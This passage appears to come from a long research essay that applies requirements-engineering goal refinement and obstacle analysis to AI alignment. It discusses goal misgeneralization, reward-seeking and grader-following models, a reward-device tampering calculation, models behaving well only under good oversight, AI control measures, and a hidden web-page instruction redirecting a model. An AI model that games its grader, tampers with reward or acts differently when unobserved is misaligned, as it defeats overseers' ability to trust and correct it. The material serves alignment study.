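Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right-hand corner of a maze, then widened the area where the cheese could appear during training. The agent kept using location as a clue until this area was quite large. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. After training with twice as many chests as keys, the agents went out of their way to collect surplus keys when keys were plentiful. Developers therefore can't assume that a little variety in training will be enough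 to teach the intended goal.

Developers can search for informative situations instead of waiting for them, for example by looking for those where the agent has high regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible score in a situation and the agent's score. Suppose an agent is meant to collect a coin, and 1% of levels have the coin in an unusual place. An agent that ignores the coin on those levels loses at most 1% of its average reward, so training may stop before correcting this. But its regret there is as large as possible, so a method that minimizes the worst regret has to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that, in an idealized setting, minimizing the worst regret prevents goal misgeneralization, whereas training on average reward does not. Focusing on the situations with the lowest scores can fail, because even a perfect agent may score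 badly in some of them.

The method still needs a source of suitable situations and a reward that is correct in each one. A game designer can supply both by moving a coin, but supplying them for language models can be much harder.

### Ambiguity that more data may not remove

The coin is still the standard illustration of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a close equivalent in language models. The correct answer to every multiple-choice question in the biased training set was A, so the reward was right each time, but the models learned to choose answers by position. This also changed their behavior on data outside the training set. Developers could remove this ambiguity by shuffling the answers.

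They can't do the same when a model might be following its grader instead of their intentions, because every situation they add to training comes with a grader, and a good grader rewards a model equally for following either. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that a wider training distribution may not correct reward-seeking. Successive versions of o3 from the run without safety training increasingly followed the grader, on average across 14 coding evaluations. Deliberately training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat had a larger effect. The average shift in its behavior toward whatever it believed the grader preferred rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

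Friedl and colleagues describe a related problem with an AI system that labels code as correct or incorrect. An engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right. The system might learn to predict whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, and the engineer can't label that code correctly for training. Friedl and colleagues prove that perfect feedback in training doesn't rule out a system that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will imitate those mistakes.

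These results are a serious objection to the hope that enough data will settle everything. But the theorem about perfect feedback assumes that the training method doesn't favor any of the candidate systems, so the method's own tendencies could still help.

### Relying on what training tends to produce

A training method's inductive biases are its tendencies to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If the biases favor the intended solution, the model may generalize correctly without seeing the decisive case. The assumption that they favor it amounts to a domain property, so developers need evidence for it.

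Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence that such tendencies are regular. They trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes, some in one stage and others in two stages, each with its own goal. They then offered the agents 276 pairs of objects, including colors and shapes absent from training. The reward had not determined which object an agent should choose from these pairs. Even so, a single score per object correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs that were left out when the scores were calculated.

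The regularities depended on details that a developer might not think to check. Goals from the first stage still had some influence after a second stage that no longer rewarded them, and reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's preferences significantly when the goals shared a feature. Shape usually mattered more than color, whereas the reverse was true in Langosco and colleagues' maze. The findings don't contradict each other, because the setups differed, but applying the rule from one maze to the other would have led to the wrong prediction.

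Brown and Young also built a method that predicts preferences from an agent's training history. If something similar worked for large models, developers could test the domain property before relying on it. They would still have to change the training if the method predicted that a model would have the wrong preferences.

Information can also come from outside the reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the usual game, then continued learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information there. It generalized to pursuing the coin. An agent can learn from unrewarded levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which one people care about, so that preference had to come from the learning algorithm.

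Demski considered getting the missing information from inner alignment. If researchers could give a model a mesa-objective that agreed with the base objective, the model would carry it into new situations. But the generalization approach would then depend on mesa-objectives again, and avoiding them was one of its main advantages. Researchers would also need a way to instill the objective that didn't rely on the same ambiguous training scores. Shah doesn't expect models to have mesa-objectives in the relevant sense, and so was not keen on the idea.

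### What "acceptable" adds

Demski and Shah agreed on another solution, requiring only that the model generalize acceptably. Whether this new refinement is complete depends on the higher-level goal it refines.

| Top goal | Are the two subgoals complete? | Are both needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing catastrophic in any situation | Yes | No, acceptable generalization is enough alone |
| Good average performance in training and nothing catastrophic in any situation | Yes | Yes |
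| Good performance in every situation | No, a model may stop working whenever something is unfamiliar | – |

The decomposition in the middle row comes closest to Shah's goal of a system that is useful in normal conditions and safe in all conditions. It is complete because each subgoal restates half of that goal. Acceptable generalization is the harder half. If "acceptable" means "not something people would judge catastrophic", researchers working on it still have most of the original problem to solve.

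Restating part of a goal isn't always a mistake, since the subgoals of any complete refinement must together imply the whole goal. The single ambulance subgoal "an ambulance arrives within 14 minutes" was empty because it left the original problem unchanged. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes a worthwhile subproblem well: it is definitely no harder than the original, it is clearly easier in some ways, and solving it would be real progress. Acceptable generalization can meet this standard because a model in an unfamiliar situation only has to avoid terrible actions, which it can often do by stopping, without knowing the right action.

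Shah suggested several ways to use this freedom. Developers could search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train on those, or inspect its internal workings. They could also train several models and let them act only when all choose the same action. Suppose one CoinRun agent has learned to seek the coin and another to seek the end of the level. When the coin is moved, they choose different actions and stop. If at least one model generalizes as people intend and stopping is harmless, the group will take only actions that this model also chooses. This is a refinement because the new subgoal no longer requires every model, or any particular one, to generalize correctly.

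The CoinRun results show how it could fail. Langosco and colleagues found the same misgeneralization across several training runs with different random starting points, so a group of those agents might all ignore the coin. For the approach to work, developers would have to make the models differ in ways that matter, and stopping would have to be safe, which it isn't for a car in fast traffic.

The word "acceptable" also needs a definition that doesn't just repeat the top goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer one possible starting point. They compare the value V that an agent achieves with two reference values. The baseline B is the value if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value O is that of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, roughly a world that nothing has arranged to suit them. The degree of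 catastrophe depends on how far V falls from B toward O, which can be written as

(B − V)/(B − O).

If B is 100 and O is 0, a robot that breaks a vase might bring the value down to 99.9, which is a degree of 0.001. An agent that undoes most of what people have built might bring it down to 20, which is a degree of 0.8. Developers could call generalization acceptable if the degree stays below a limit they choose.

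This gives "acceptable" its own meaning, but V is an expected value, so a likely gain can outweigh a possible disaster. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of raising the value to 110 and otherwise reduces it to 0. The expected value is 104.5, which is above the baseline, so the agent doesn't count as catastrophic. A safety subgoal would also need a limit on the probability of very bad outcomes. And since the values depend on what people want, the definition doesn't include a way for developers to measure them in a new situation.

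### Being right until the next retraining

Shah also replied to Demski that a system has to be right only in the situations that actually arise, not in every conceivable one. If developers retrain it regularly, it has to be right only in those that arise before the next retraining.

The bound wε shows how much retraining can help. Suppose that no situation more than doubles in frequency between retrainings, and that each retraining brings the failure rate back to 0.1%. The rate then never exceeds 0.2%. Without retraining, a situation could become 1,024 times as common after ten such periods. The bound would then be about 102%, which doesn't rule out any failure rate.

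This is the most defensible version of the route. If a model performs well in training and behaves acceptably until the next retraining, that is enough for safety over that period, and developers can work toward both without identifying the model's goal. But this assumes developers can recognize and correct failures in time. A situation that has never occurred still has no finite w. As with the low-stakes condition, retraining also comes too late if the first failure is irreversible, for instance because the system has taken control of its own training.

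## Is every part needed, and can all the parts hold at once?

A refinement can guarantee its goal and still be a bad plan. It may require hard work that another refinement would avoid, or its subgoals may be impossible to achieve together. The minimality and consistency conditions in KAOS rule out some of these faults but not others.

### Needed for the guarantee, or needed for safety?

Inner alignment passes the minimality test on Demski's objective-focused route, because without it a very competent model with a good reward could still chase red objects. This shows only that this route's subgoals need inner alignment to guarantee safety. The generalization-focused route does not require it. A subgoal is necessary for safety itself only if every safe system meets it, including systems built in ways nobody has thought of yet.

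Hubinger said that inner alignment isn't required for impact alignment. Outer and inner alignment can both fail in a system that does no harm. Suppose an office robot earns reward whenever a camera shows a clean floor. The policy that earns the most reward is to hang a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera, so the reward isn't outer aligned. But the robot could never reach the camera during training, and it came to value clean floors instead of clean pictures. It therefore cleans the floor, but on the strict reading it isn't inner aligned either, because its goal doesn't favor the policy that earns the most reward.

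The correlation formula from the test of transitivity allows the same thing. If the model's objective and people's preferences each have a correlation of only 0.6 with the reward, the upper limit on their correlation with each other is 0.6 × 0.6 + (1 − 0.6²) = 1. They can agree perfectly if, apart from the reward, the model values exactly what people value. Developers would be unwise to count on this unless they had reason to think training tends to produce it.

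### Turner's case against both parts

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks developers should aim for something like the cleaning robot. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner (2022) criticizes a three-step plan in which developers very accurately capture what they want in an objective, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner calls the first step "robust grading".

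The argument starts from the difference between wanting something and wanting a high grade for it. If developers train an AI to maximize an expert's estimate of how many diamonds its plans will produce, and inner alignment succeeds completely, the AI will want a high estimate. It will make diamonds only if that is the best way it can find to get one.

The next premise is that some of the enormous number of plans the AI can consider will score better by fooling the expert. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective has inputs that score highly for reasons unrelated to what it was meant to measure. An AI that aims for high scores will look for those inputs, so the developers have built a system that works against its own grader.

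Turner also notes that researchers have not found an objective that is safe to maximize even for making diamonds, or for copying one strawberry and then stopping. These goals are far simpler than human values, so Turner infers that much of the difficulty comes from robust grading itself.

Developers could avoid this difficulty if the objective didn't have to express what they want. Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Each loss or reward changes the network's parameters a little, and developers care about the network that results. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws, but the treats lead to the behavior the trainer wants.

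Turner's last premise is that human values are inner alignment failures with respect to the brain's reward system. For example, a soldier who jumps on a grenade to save friends is not trying to activate his brain's reward circuits, although those circuits helped to form his loyalty. Turner concludes that insisting on inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced such values. Turner puts the strength of this evidence at about one bit, which roughly doubles the odds against the outer/inner approach.

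Turner suspects that robust grading is harder than the whole alignment problem, and that complete inner alignment may be too. If a safe system required outer alignment, that part couldn't be harder than the whole, because solving the whole problem would include solving it. The claim makes sense only because a safe system might not need an outer-aligned objective.

Turner's argument concerns the difficulty of achieving the subgoals, which is a reason to choose a different branch of the OR-refinement. It could be entirely right even if outer alignment, inner alignment and competence together guaranteed safety. Turner doesn't give a countermodel to that implication, which would be a competent system that meets both subgoals but still does harm.

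One reader accepted that robust grading is extremely hard and that loss functions only shape a model, but concluded that this makes alignment harder, because developers have even less control over a model's goal if the loss doesn't determine it. This is a good reply to Turner's optimism, though it doesn't show that outer or inner alignment is necessary. Turner's alternative depends on predicting which values a given training process will produce. Brown and Young could do this for agents in mazes, but the patterns they found depended on details such as the order of the training stages.

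In Turner's essay, an imagined defender of outer alignment objects that people can control a reward function much better than they can control a model's learned values. Turner agrees, but answers that an inner-aligned model also needs a particular internal structure, which nobody has described in detail. The defender also points out that rewarding good behavior and penalizing bad behavior works in practice. Turner recommends doing this too, as long as nobody expects the reward to state completely what people want. For chess, where a program can check exactly who has won, Turner is happy to reward winning and leave the rest to training.

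Hubinger has since moved some way toward this view, calling it "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology" to presume that developers should find an aligned loss function and then a model that optimizes it. Hubinger also gave Turner a looser definition, in which the aim is a model with the goal the reward describes. If a trainer rewards an agent for reaching gold coins, the aim is an agent that cares about gold coins, even if a fake video could fool the trainer into giving the reward. Turner objects much less to this version. But if the reward is the same for gold and silver coins, the training method's inductive biases determine which the agent comes to care about, so the ambiguity of the CoinRun agent returns.

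### A danger and a plan for meeting it

In a 2024 discussion of why the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" cause so much confusion, one participant pointed out that people use them both for threat models, which describe how things could go wrong, and for proposals to prevent it. In the outer misalignment threat model, bad feedback produces a misaligned AI, while in the inner misalignment one, the AI ends up misaligned despite good feedback. The corresponding proposal is to provide good feedback and get the AI to try to do well according to that feedback.

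Developers can guard against a threat without carrying out the proposal named after it. The participant's example was AI control, which aims to prevent harm from a model even if it has bad goals. The software company whose model deletes backups, for instance, could use a separate program to review every command, and could keep one backup where the model can't reach it. The model would still have the goal of gaining disk space, so inner alignment would remain unsolved, but the customers would keep their data. Inner misalignment can therefore be a real threat even if Turner is right that inner alignment is the wrong solution.

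Another participant described an AI that earns reward for correct answers and kidnaps people to make them ask easy questions. Some would blame the reward for not penalizing kidnapping. Others would say that the reward was right for answering questions and that training should have kept the AI to that task. The participant suggested deciding in advance what the reward designers and the training team are each responsible for.

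If either team's fix would prevent the kidnapping, neither fix is necessary, so a plan that includes both isn't minimal. It may still be the better plan. If each fix has a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. The minimality test assumes that every subgoal will be achieved, which makes a backup redundant. Engineers who expect some subgoals to fail have good reason to keep the backup.

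The first participant also argued that feedback only has to be good enough for the particular AI that training produces. That AI may be no smarter than people, and overseers may be able to use its knowledge to check its work. The grader then doesn't have to withstand every conceivable opponent, which weakens Turner's premise about plans that fool the grader. Turner had already objected to the similar idea that the grader could improve along with the AI. The grader would still have to judge correctly every plan the AI is smart enough to consider, and Turner doubts that anyone could guarantee this. They therefore disagree largely about whether oversight can keep pace with the models it oversees.

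### Can any objective be outer aligned?

Outer alignment might be impossible as well as expensive. A reader of Hubinger's 2020 definitions objected that a model receives only a finite number of inputs, so it could score perfectly by memorizing the answers.

A translation model might receive exactly one million different sentences before its owners retire it. The model could be a table that lists the best translation of each of these sentences and answers anything else with insults. This table would perform optimally on every input it ever receives. If it doesn't count as intent aligned, the objective isn't outer aligned, because outer alignment requires every optimal model to be intent aligned. No objective would then be outer aligned, since someone could construct a table like this for any of them.

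Hubinger's implication, "If the objective is outer aligned and the model is objective robust, the model is intent aligned", would still be true, but only because the first condition never holds. That would make it useless, since the same conditions would also imply that the model will insult everyone. The refinement would pass the completeness test but fail the consistency test, like the ambulance plan with contradictory time limits.

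The reader suggested requiring optimal answers to every input the model could encounter. Hubinger replied that this is stronger than necessary and harder to define, because it depends on what might have happened. The model only needs to give the best answer to every input it actually receives, in training or after deployment. The translation table meets this standard and never insults anybody, because it never receives the sentences that would trigger an insult.

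This reply answers the objection to outer alignment if intent alignment also depends only on the inputs that actually arrive. If a perfect observer may test the table on other sentences, the observer will find the insults and the objection returns. A second reader remained unconvinced, because a table of memorized answers doesn't seem to be trying to do what anyone wants. The reply would also give the training team a subgoal that depends on future events, since nobody can know during training which inputs will arrive later. Such a subgoal is unrealizable under Letier and van Lamsweerde's conditions.

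Hubinger accepted that outer alignment begins to break down as a concept when the reward isn't well defined over the whole world. Turner adds that "infinite data" is unclear in reinforcement learning, because a model's behavior affects which data it collects. Similarly, someone who loves candy and has sworn never to see a dentist won't learn what a visit to the dentist is like, however long they live.

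Turner also argues that no reward produced by a physical device can be outer aligned for an AI that can tamper with the device. Suppose honest work earns one point an hour for 10,000 hours. An AI that attacks the device loses 1,000 points an hour for the five hours before it gains control, then sets its reward to a million points an hour. The 5,000-point penalty hardly affects its total. A larger penalty wouldn't help if the AI could set its later reward high enough to outweigh it.

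If no reward is outer aligned, Hubinger's implication is again only vacuously true. One way to avoid this is to define the base objective as a mathematical rule, such as "one point for every clean floor". Tampering with the device earns nothing under this rule because it doesn't change how many floors are clean. But the training process receives only the numbers that the device produces. Another way is to add the domain property that the AI can't reach the device. The refinement is then consistent, but it covers only systems for which that is true.

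### When work on one part sets back another

Compatible subgoals may still be hard to achieve together, because work toward one may undo progress on another. Turner gives a mostly theoretical example involving adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that make a model misbehave and then penalize the misbehavior. Suppose a model already cares about people, and the search finds a situation in which it wrongly believes that someone outside the laboratory will die if it waits for permission to leave. The model goes to help and receives a penalty. The penalty makes it more obedient but may also make it care less about saving people.

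Varied training helped the CoinRun agents find the coin, but it may have a similar side effect. *Physics of RL*, which presents a mathematical toy model of reinforcement learning, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model works out what will earn a high reward and then does that. To test such arguments, researchers need to measure what training favors. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for this called trait selection decomposition, which describes the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning.

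A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), describes how a trait can spread even if the reward function ignores it. It uses the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track how a trait's average level changes under selection. In the simplest case, where answers become more common in proportion to their reward, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward.

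The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers with the trait tend to get higher rewards than answers without it. Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these get an average reward of 0.8 while the rest average 0.6. The overall average is 0.62, so after one round the share of answers with the trait rises to 0.1 × 0.8/0.62, or about 12.9%. If no answers had the trait at the start, the share would stay at zero, as it did in the paper's simulations. The Price equation tracked the trait very closely in those simulations at various starting levels and strengths of correlation.

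Variety matters because some skills carry over from one environment to another better than others. Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of practice equally among N environments, and practice in one environment is worth a fraction t as much in each of the others. As a share of the total, the useful practice for each environment is

(1 + (N − 1)t)/N.

With a single environment, this is 1 for any skill. With 100 environments, it is about 0.5 for a skill that transfers well (t = 0.5) but only about 0.02 for a specialized trick (t = 0.01). If working out what graders want transfers well, variety gives it a large advantage over specialized tricks. Hubinger and colleagues' argument that variety favors mesa-optimizers has the same form.

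The toy model in *Physics of RL* includes this kind of transfer. It relies on several assumptions, and its author warns that they may be unrealistic:

- Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't.
- The model can learn to get a perfect score either way.
- Each approach improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and practice with one doesn't help the other.
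- The model trains on all environments at once, and the benefits from different environments simply add up.

Under these assumptions, adding environments favors reward-seeking if it starts with higher average skill than direct ways of doing the tasks and transfers at least as well as they do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to win.

Readers questioned both the advantage and the transfer. One wanted the model to include a penalty for each skill. If a reward-seeker still has to learn how to do every task, thinking about reward may be extra work that training removes. The same reader noted that arithmetic also transfers well and doesn't involve seeking reward. A habit of doing what the user asked could transfer just as widely. The calculation above gives a reason to expect broad strategies to replace narrow tricks, but it doesn't determine which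 broad strategy will do so.

The evidence from trained models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 from a run without safety training followed the grader more than earlier ones. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect when it applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't turn every model into a reward-seeker. Neither result isolates the effect of variety in training environments, which would require training otherwise identical models on different numbers of environments.

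If varied training does favor reward-seeking, the harm could be hard to notice. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model might consider faking its test results but do the work properly because it expects the grader to catch it. Meinke expects a competent reward-seeker to behave well under good oversight and badly once it predicts that the grader is absent or easy to fool. In Demski's terms, varied training could then improve alignment on the training distribution and capability robustness while making objective robustness worse, and a team that measured only the first two would see steady improvement.

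### Whose intentions?

People's goals can also conflict in ways that the consistency test misses. A library may want every book back within two weeks, while its readers want to keep each book for as long as they need. These goals are consistent, since every reader might finish in time, and they conflict only when somebody needs a book for longer.

KAOS calls such goals divergent, and it calls the circumstance that brings them into conflict a boundary condition. Formally, goals G<sub>1</sub>, …, G<sub>n</sub> are divergent if there is a condition B such that:

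- {B, G<sub>1</sub>, …, G<sub>n</sub>, Dom} ⊨ false, so the goals can't all hold when B does.
- For each i, {B, all the goals except G<sub>i</sub>, Dom} ⊭ false, so dropping any one goal removes the conflict.
- B can actually occur in the domain.

The ordinary consistency test checks only whether some situation satisfies all the goals. The library's goals pass because some readers are fast. An engineer looking for divergence checks whether some realistic situation makes the goals incompatible.

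Alignment has a divergence of this kind between the goal that a system does what its operator intends and the goal that it does nothing the people it affects would judge harmful. The boundary condition is that the operator intends something harmful, because the system then can't meet both goals. Mark, who keeps his recommendation system running after learning that it polarizes its users, shows that this can happen. Korinek and Balwit make the conflict explicit by separating direct from social alignment. Hubinger's tree obscures it, because "people" could mean the operator or everyone. Two teams that read the word differently could both report success on their parts of the tree while working toward different goals.

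Van Lamsweerde and colleagues recommend looking for boundary conditions early and resolving the conflicts while the goals are still easy to change. One option is to prevent the condition. The library can buy more copies and lend some for longer, and an AI company can refuse access to customers who plan to do harm. Another is to weaken a goal. The library can allow renewals when nobody else is waiting, and the AI company can require its system to do what the operator intends unless doing so would seriously harm others.

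Weakening a goal at the top of the tree changes the subgoals below it. Under the new rule, a reward that measures only the operator's satisfaction is no longer outer aligned, and the model has to recognize serious harm in unfamiliar situations. The teams working on those parts need to know about the exception before they start.

Some disagreements leave no acceptable action. Suppose a city with three equally large groups of voters asks an AI system to choose a budget that puts hospitals, schools or roads first.

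| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospitals | Schools | Roads |
| 2 | Schools | Roads | Hospitals |
| 3 | Roads | Hospitals | Schools |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer hospitals to schools, groups 1 and 2 prefer schools to roads, and groups 2 and 3 prefer roads to hospitals. If "people would judge it bad" means that a majority would rather have another available budget, every choice is bad. No system that has to choose one can be impact aligned in this city, so any set of subgoals meant to guarantee impact alignment there is either incomplete or inconsistent. Korinek and Balwit avoid the problem by requiring the system to follow only the rankings that society generally agrees on. This makes the goal achievable, but it allows all three budgets, and for each one, two-thirds of the city would vote to replace it.

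## How can missing subgoals be found?

A reader who requests a library book may wait forever, even if copies keep coming back, because somebody else borrows each one first. The goal "every requested book eventually reaches the reader" then fails, although nobody has broken a rule. A librarian who anticipates this can add a subgoal, such as keeping each returned copy for the person who has waited longest. Van Lamsweerde and Letier developed obstacle analysis, a method for finding such cases systematically. Engineers start from a goal, work out what could defeat it, and use each answer to improve the goal tree.

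### What counts as an obstacle

With Dom again standing for the known domain properties, a condition O is an obstacle to a goal G if it meets two requirements:

- Obstruction: {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G. If O occurs and the domain properties are true, the goal must fail.
- Domain consistency: {O, Dom} ⊭ false. The domain properties leave O possible.

The consistency requirement saves engineers from guarding against impossible events. Suppose a device should raise an alarm whenever it is running and its pressure is too low, but the alarm is silent during startup. The goal would fail if the pressure dropped while the device was both running and starting up, but this can't happen if the device is never in both modes at once.

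Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend looking for obstacles to the lowest subgoals in the tree, each of which is assigned to a single agent. It is easier to see how a specific task could go wrong than how a broad aim could, and if a subgoal fails, all the goals that depend on it are no longer guaranteed.

They offer a checklist for a quick search. If an agent needs information to do its job, the information may be missing, late or wrong. It may be wrong because somebody supplied it incorrectly, because it is out of date, or because the agent has confused it with something else, such as by mixing up units of measurement. An engineer who applied this list to the invented hospital system would have had a reason to ask about units before the new equipment arrived. The checklist doesn't guarantee that the engineer will find every obstacle.

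### Working backward from failure

The more formal technique is called regression. For a goal of the form C ⇒ T, meaning that T is true whenever C is, it has three steps:

1. Negate the goal. This gives ◊(C ∧ ¬T): at some point, C is true and T is not.
2. Find something that T requires, which is a domain property of the form T ⇒ N. This is equivalent to ¬N ⇒ ¬T, so T fails whenever N does.
3. Replace ¬T with ¬N. The result, ◊(C ∧ ¬N), is a more specific way for the goal to fail.

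Engineers can then ask what N requires and repeat the last two steps. For example, one ambulance goal is that an incident is eventually resolved once an ambulance arrives. Resolving an incident requires that injured people get the care they need, so one obstacle is that someone never gets it even though an ambulance came. Care requires the right equipment, so a more specific obstacle is that the ambulance doesn't carry that equipment.

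If nobody has written down what T requires, engineers can ask people who know the domain. Van Lamsweerde considers this a benefit of the method, because the search for obstacles also uncovers domain properties.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried these techniques on the London ambulance dispatch system, which failed twice in October and November 1992. The obstacles they identified covered the problems that had occurred and many others that could have. However, they had reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry into those failures, so this is weak evidence that they would have found the problems beforehand. Their results for a meeting scheduler are more convincing. Colin Potts, who introduced the idea of obstacles, had informally found 17 for that system, and the formal techniques produced all 17 and about a dozen more.

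### The wheels on the runway

Van Lamsweerde and Letier explain completeness with an example about reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing by directing engine thrust forward. The goal is that reverse thrust is available whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway:

MovingOnRunway ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled.

The software uses the wheels as a sign that the aircraft has landed, so the goal has two subgoals:

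MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning

WheelsTurning ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled.

Together they entail the goal, so the refinement is complete. The software can guarantee that turning wheels enable reverse thrust, but it can only assume that the wheels turn when the aircraft moves on the runway. That assumption fails if

◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning).

To find out how this could happen, we ask what must be true for the wheels to turn. Regression through each of the three known domain properties gives an obstacle.

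| Domain property | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| WheelsTurning ⇒ WheelsOut | The aircraft moves on the runway and its wheels are not out |
| WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬WheelsBlocked | The aircraft moves on the runway and its wheels are blocked |
| WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬Aquaplaning | The aircraft moves on the runway and its wheels slide on a layer of water |

A set of obstacles O<sub>1</sub>, …, O<sub>n</sub> is domain-complete for a goal G if

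{¬O<sub>1</sub>, …, ¬O<sub>n</sub>, Dom} ⊨ G.

In words, the goal must hold if none of the obstacles occurs. Here G is the assumption that the wheels turn, and the three obstacles in the table don't pass this test. In one countermodel, an aircraft is moving on the runway without aquaplaning, and its wheels are out and unblocked but not turning. None of the obstacles has occurred, and the three domain properties are true because they only restrict wheels that turn, but the assumption is false.

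The table lists things that turning wheels need, but nothing in it implies that these are enough. The set becomes complete if the engineers also know that

MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning ⇒ WheelsTurning.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier give a general procedure for discovering whether something like this is missing. Engineers write down the case in which the goal fails and none of the listed obstacles has occurred. For the runway, this leftover case is

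O* = ◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning).

They then check whether O* is possible in the domain. If they know the extra property, O* contradicts it, so the original set is complete. If O* is possible, they look for more specific causes of it, add these to the set, and form a new leftover case.

Adding O* to the set always makes it complete, because O* covers every failure that doesn't involve a listed obstacle. But "the wheels don't turn for some other reason" gives engineers nothing specific to fix, so a useful analysis has to replace O* with particular causes or show that it can't happen.

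*Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness* (Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool that automates much of this search. In the paper's simplest example, a train should stop when a signal is set to "stop". The known domain properties are that the train stops only if the driver responds and the signal is visible.

The tool builds a model of every history that these properties allow, then finds one in which the train fails to stop and one in which it stops. A learning program proposes conditions that explain the failure but are absent from the success, such as a driver who ignores the signal. An engineer selects a condition, the tool rules it out, and the search starts again, perhaps finding a signal hidden by fog. The search ends when no remaining history violates the goal. Alrajeh and colleagues note that even this kind of completeness is "bounded by what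 we know about the domain".

### A leftover case at Warsaw

A real accident suggests that the extra property about wheels is false, even though it sounds obviously true. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 approached Warsaw faster than usual because its crew had received warnings of sudden wind changes. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the right main landing gear touched the wet runway 770 meters from its start, and the left touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters. The aircraft's systems unlocked reverse thrust and the spoilers, panels that reduce the lift from the wings, only after the left gear touched down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

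For part of those nine seconds, the aircraft was moving on the runway with its left wheels still in the air. Those wheels were extended, and they couldn't be aquaplaning because they weren't touching water. Even if nothing blocked them, the runway couldn't turn them. "The wheels are not touching the ground" is therefore an instance of the leftover case, although Van Lamsweerde and Letier do not discuss this instance.

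An engineer could keep the extra property true by defining "moving on the runway" to mean that all the wheels are on the ground. The set of obstacles would then be complete again, but the goal would no longer cover a case like the Warsaw landing, in which the aircraft badly needed to slow down.

The real aircraft was designed more carefully than the one in the example. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, explains that reverse thrust required either both main wheels on the ground, or one on the ground and turning at a rate equivalent to at least 72 knots. (The official extracts mention the 72-knot condition only for the wheel brakes.) Leyman estimates that when the nose wheel touched down at about 149 knots, the wings still supported 49.5 tonnes and the landing gear only 9.3 tonnes. With so little weight on worn tires, the right wheels aquaplaned on the flooded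 runway and didn't reach the required speed. Either condition would have been enough, but neither was met, each for a different reason.

### Obstacles to having the right objective

The same procedure can test an alignment subgoal. The analysis that follows is a new application of Van Lamsweerde and Letier's definitions, not one that they or others have published. The subgoal is that a deployed model's objective matches the base objective:

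Deployed ⇒ ObjectiveMatches.

For simplicity, "matches" means that the two objectives are the same. The negation is that at some point the model is deployed and the two objectives differ.

The next step is to ask what a match requires. Three plausible answers are that the training data separate the intended goal from its rivals, that the model's aims don't depend on whether it thinks it is being tested, and that its aims survive later training and anything it stores in memory. None of these conditions is strictly necessary, because a model may have the right objective by luck. They are therefore not domain properties, and negating one isn't enough to produce an obstacle. To make the goal fail, each obstacle must also include the model's bad luck in ending up with the wrong objective.

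| Candidate condition | How a model could match without it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Training data separate the intended goal from its rivals | Training happens to favor the intended goal | The data fit a rival goal equally well, and the model learns the rival |
| Aims don't depend on whether the model thinks it is in a test | The model has the right aim whenever it is in real use | The model's aim changes with this belief, and it has the wrong aim at some point in real use |
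| Aims survive later training and memory | Later training corrects a wrong aim | The model starts with the right aim, and later training or stored notes replace it |

Each obstacle in the last column would mean that the subgoal fails, and each seems possible. The CoinRun agents behaved as though they had learned a rival goal. Barzdukas and colleagues' model answered or refused depending on a label, which shows that training can tie behavior to a cue. A sign that the model is being tested could be such a cue. Brown and Young's agents changed their preferences after a second stage of training. All this evidence is behavioral, so it supports the obstacles only to the extent that behavior reveals an objective.

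The leftover case is that a deployed model has the wrong objective and none of these three things has happened. At least four situations fit this description:

- The training data did separate the intended goal from its rivals, but training stopped before it had removed a wrong goal.
- A hidden instruction on a web page gives the model somebody else's goal for the length of one task. Nobody has retrained the model, and it stores nothing in memory.
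- The model has a collection of habits and no overall objective, so it has nothing that could match.
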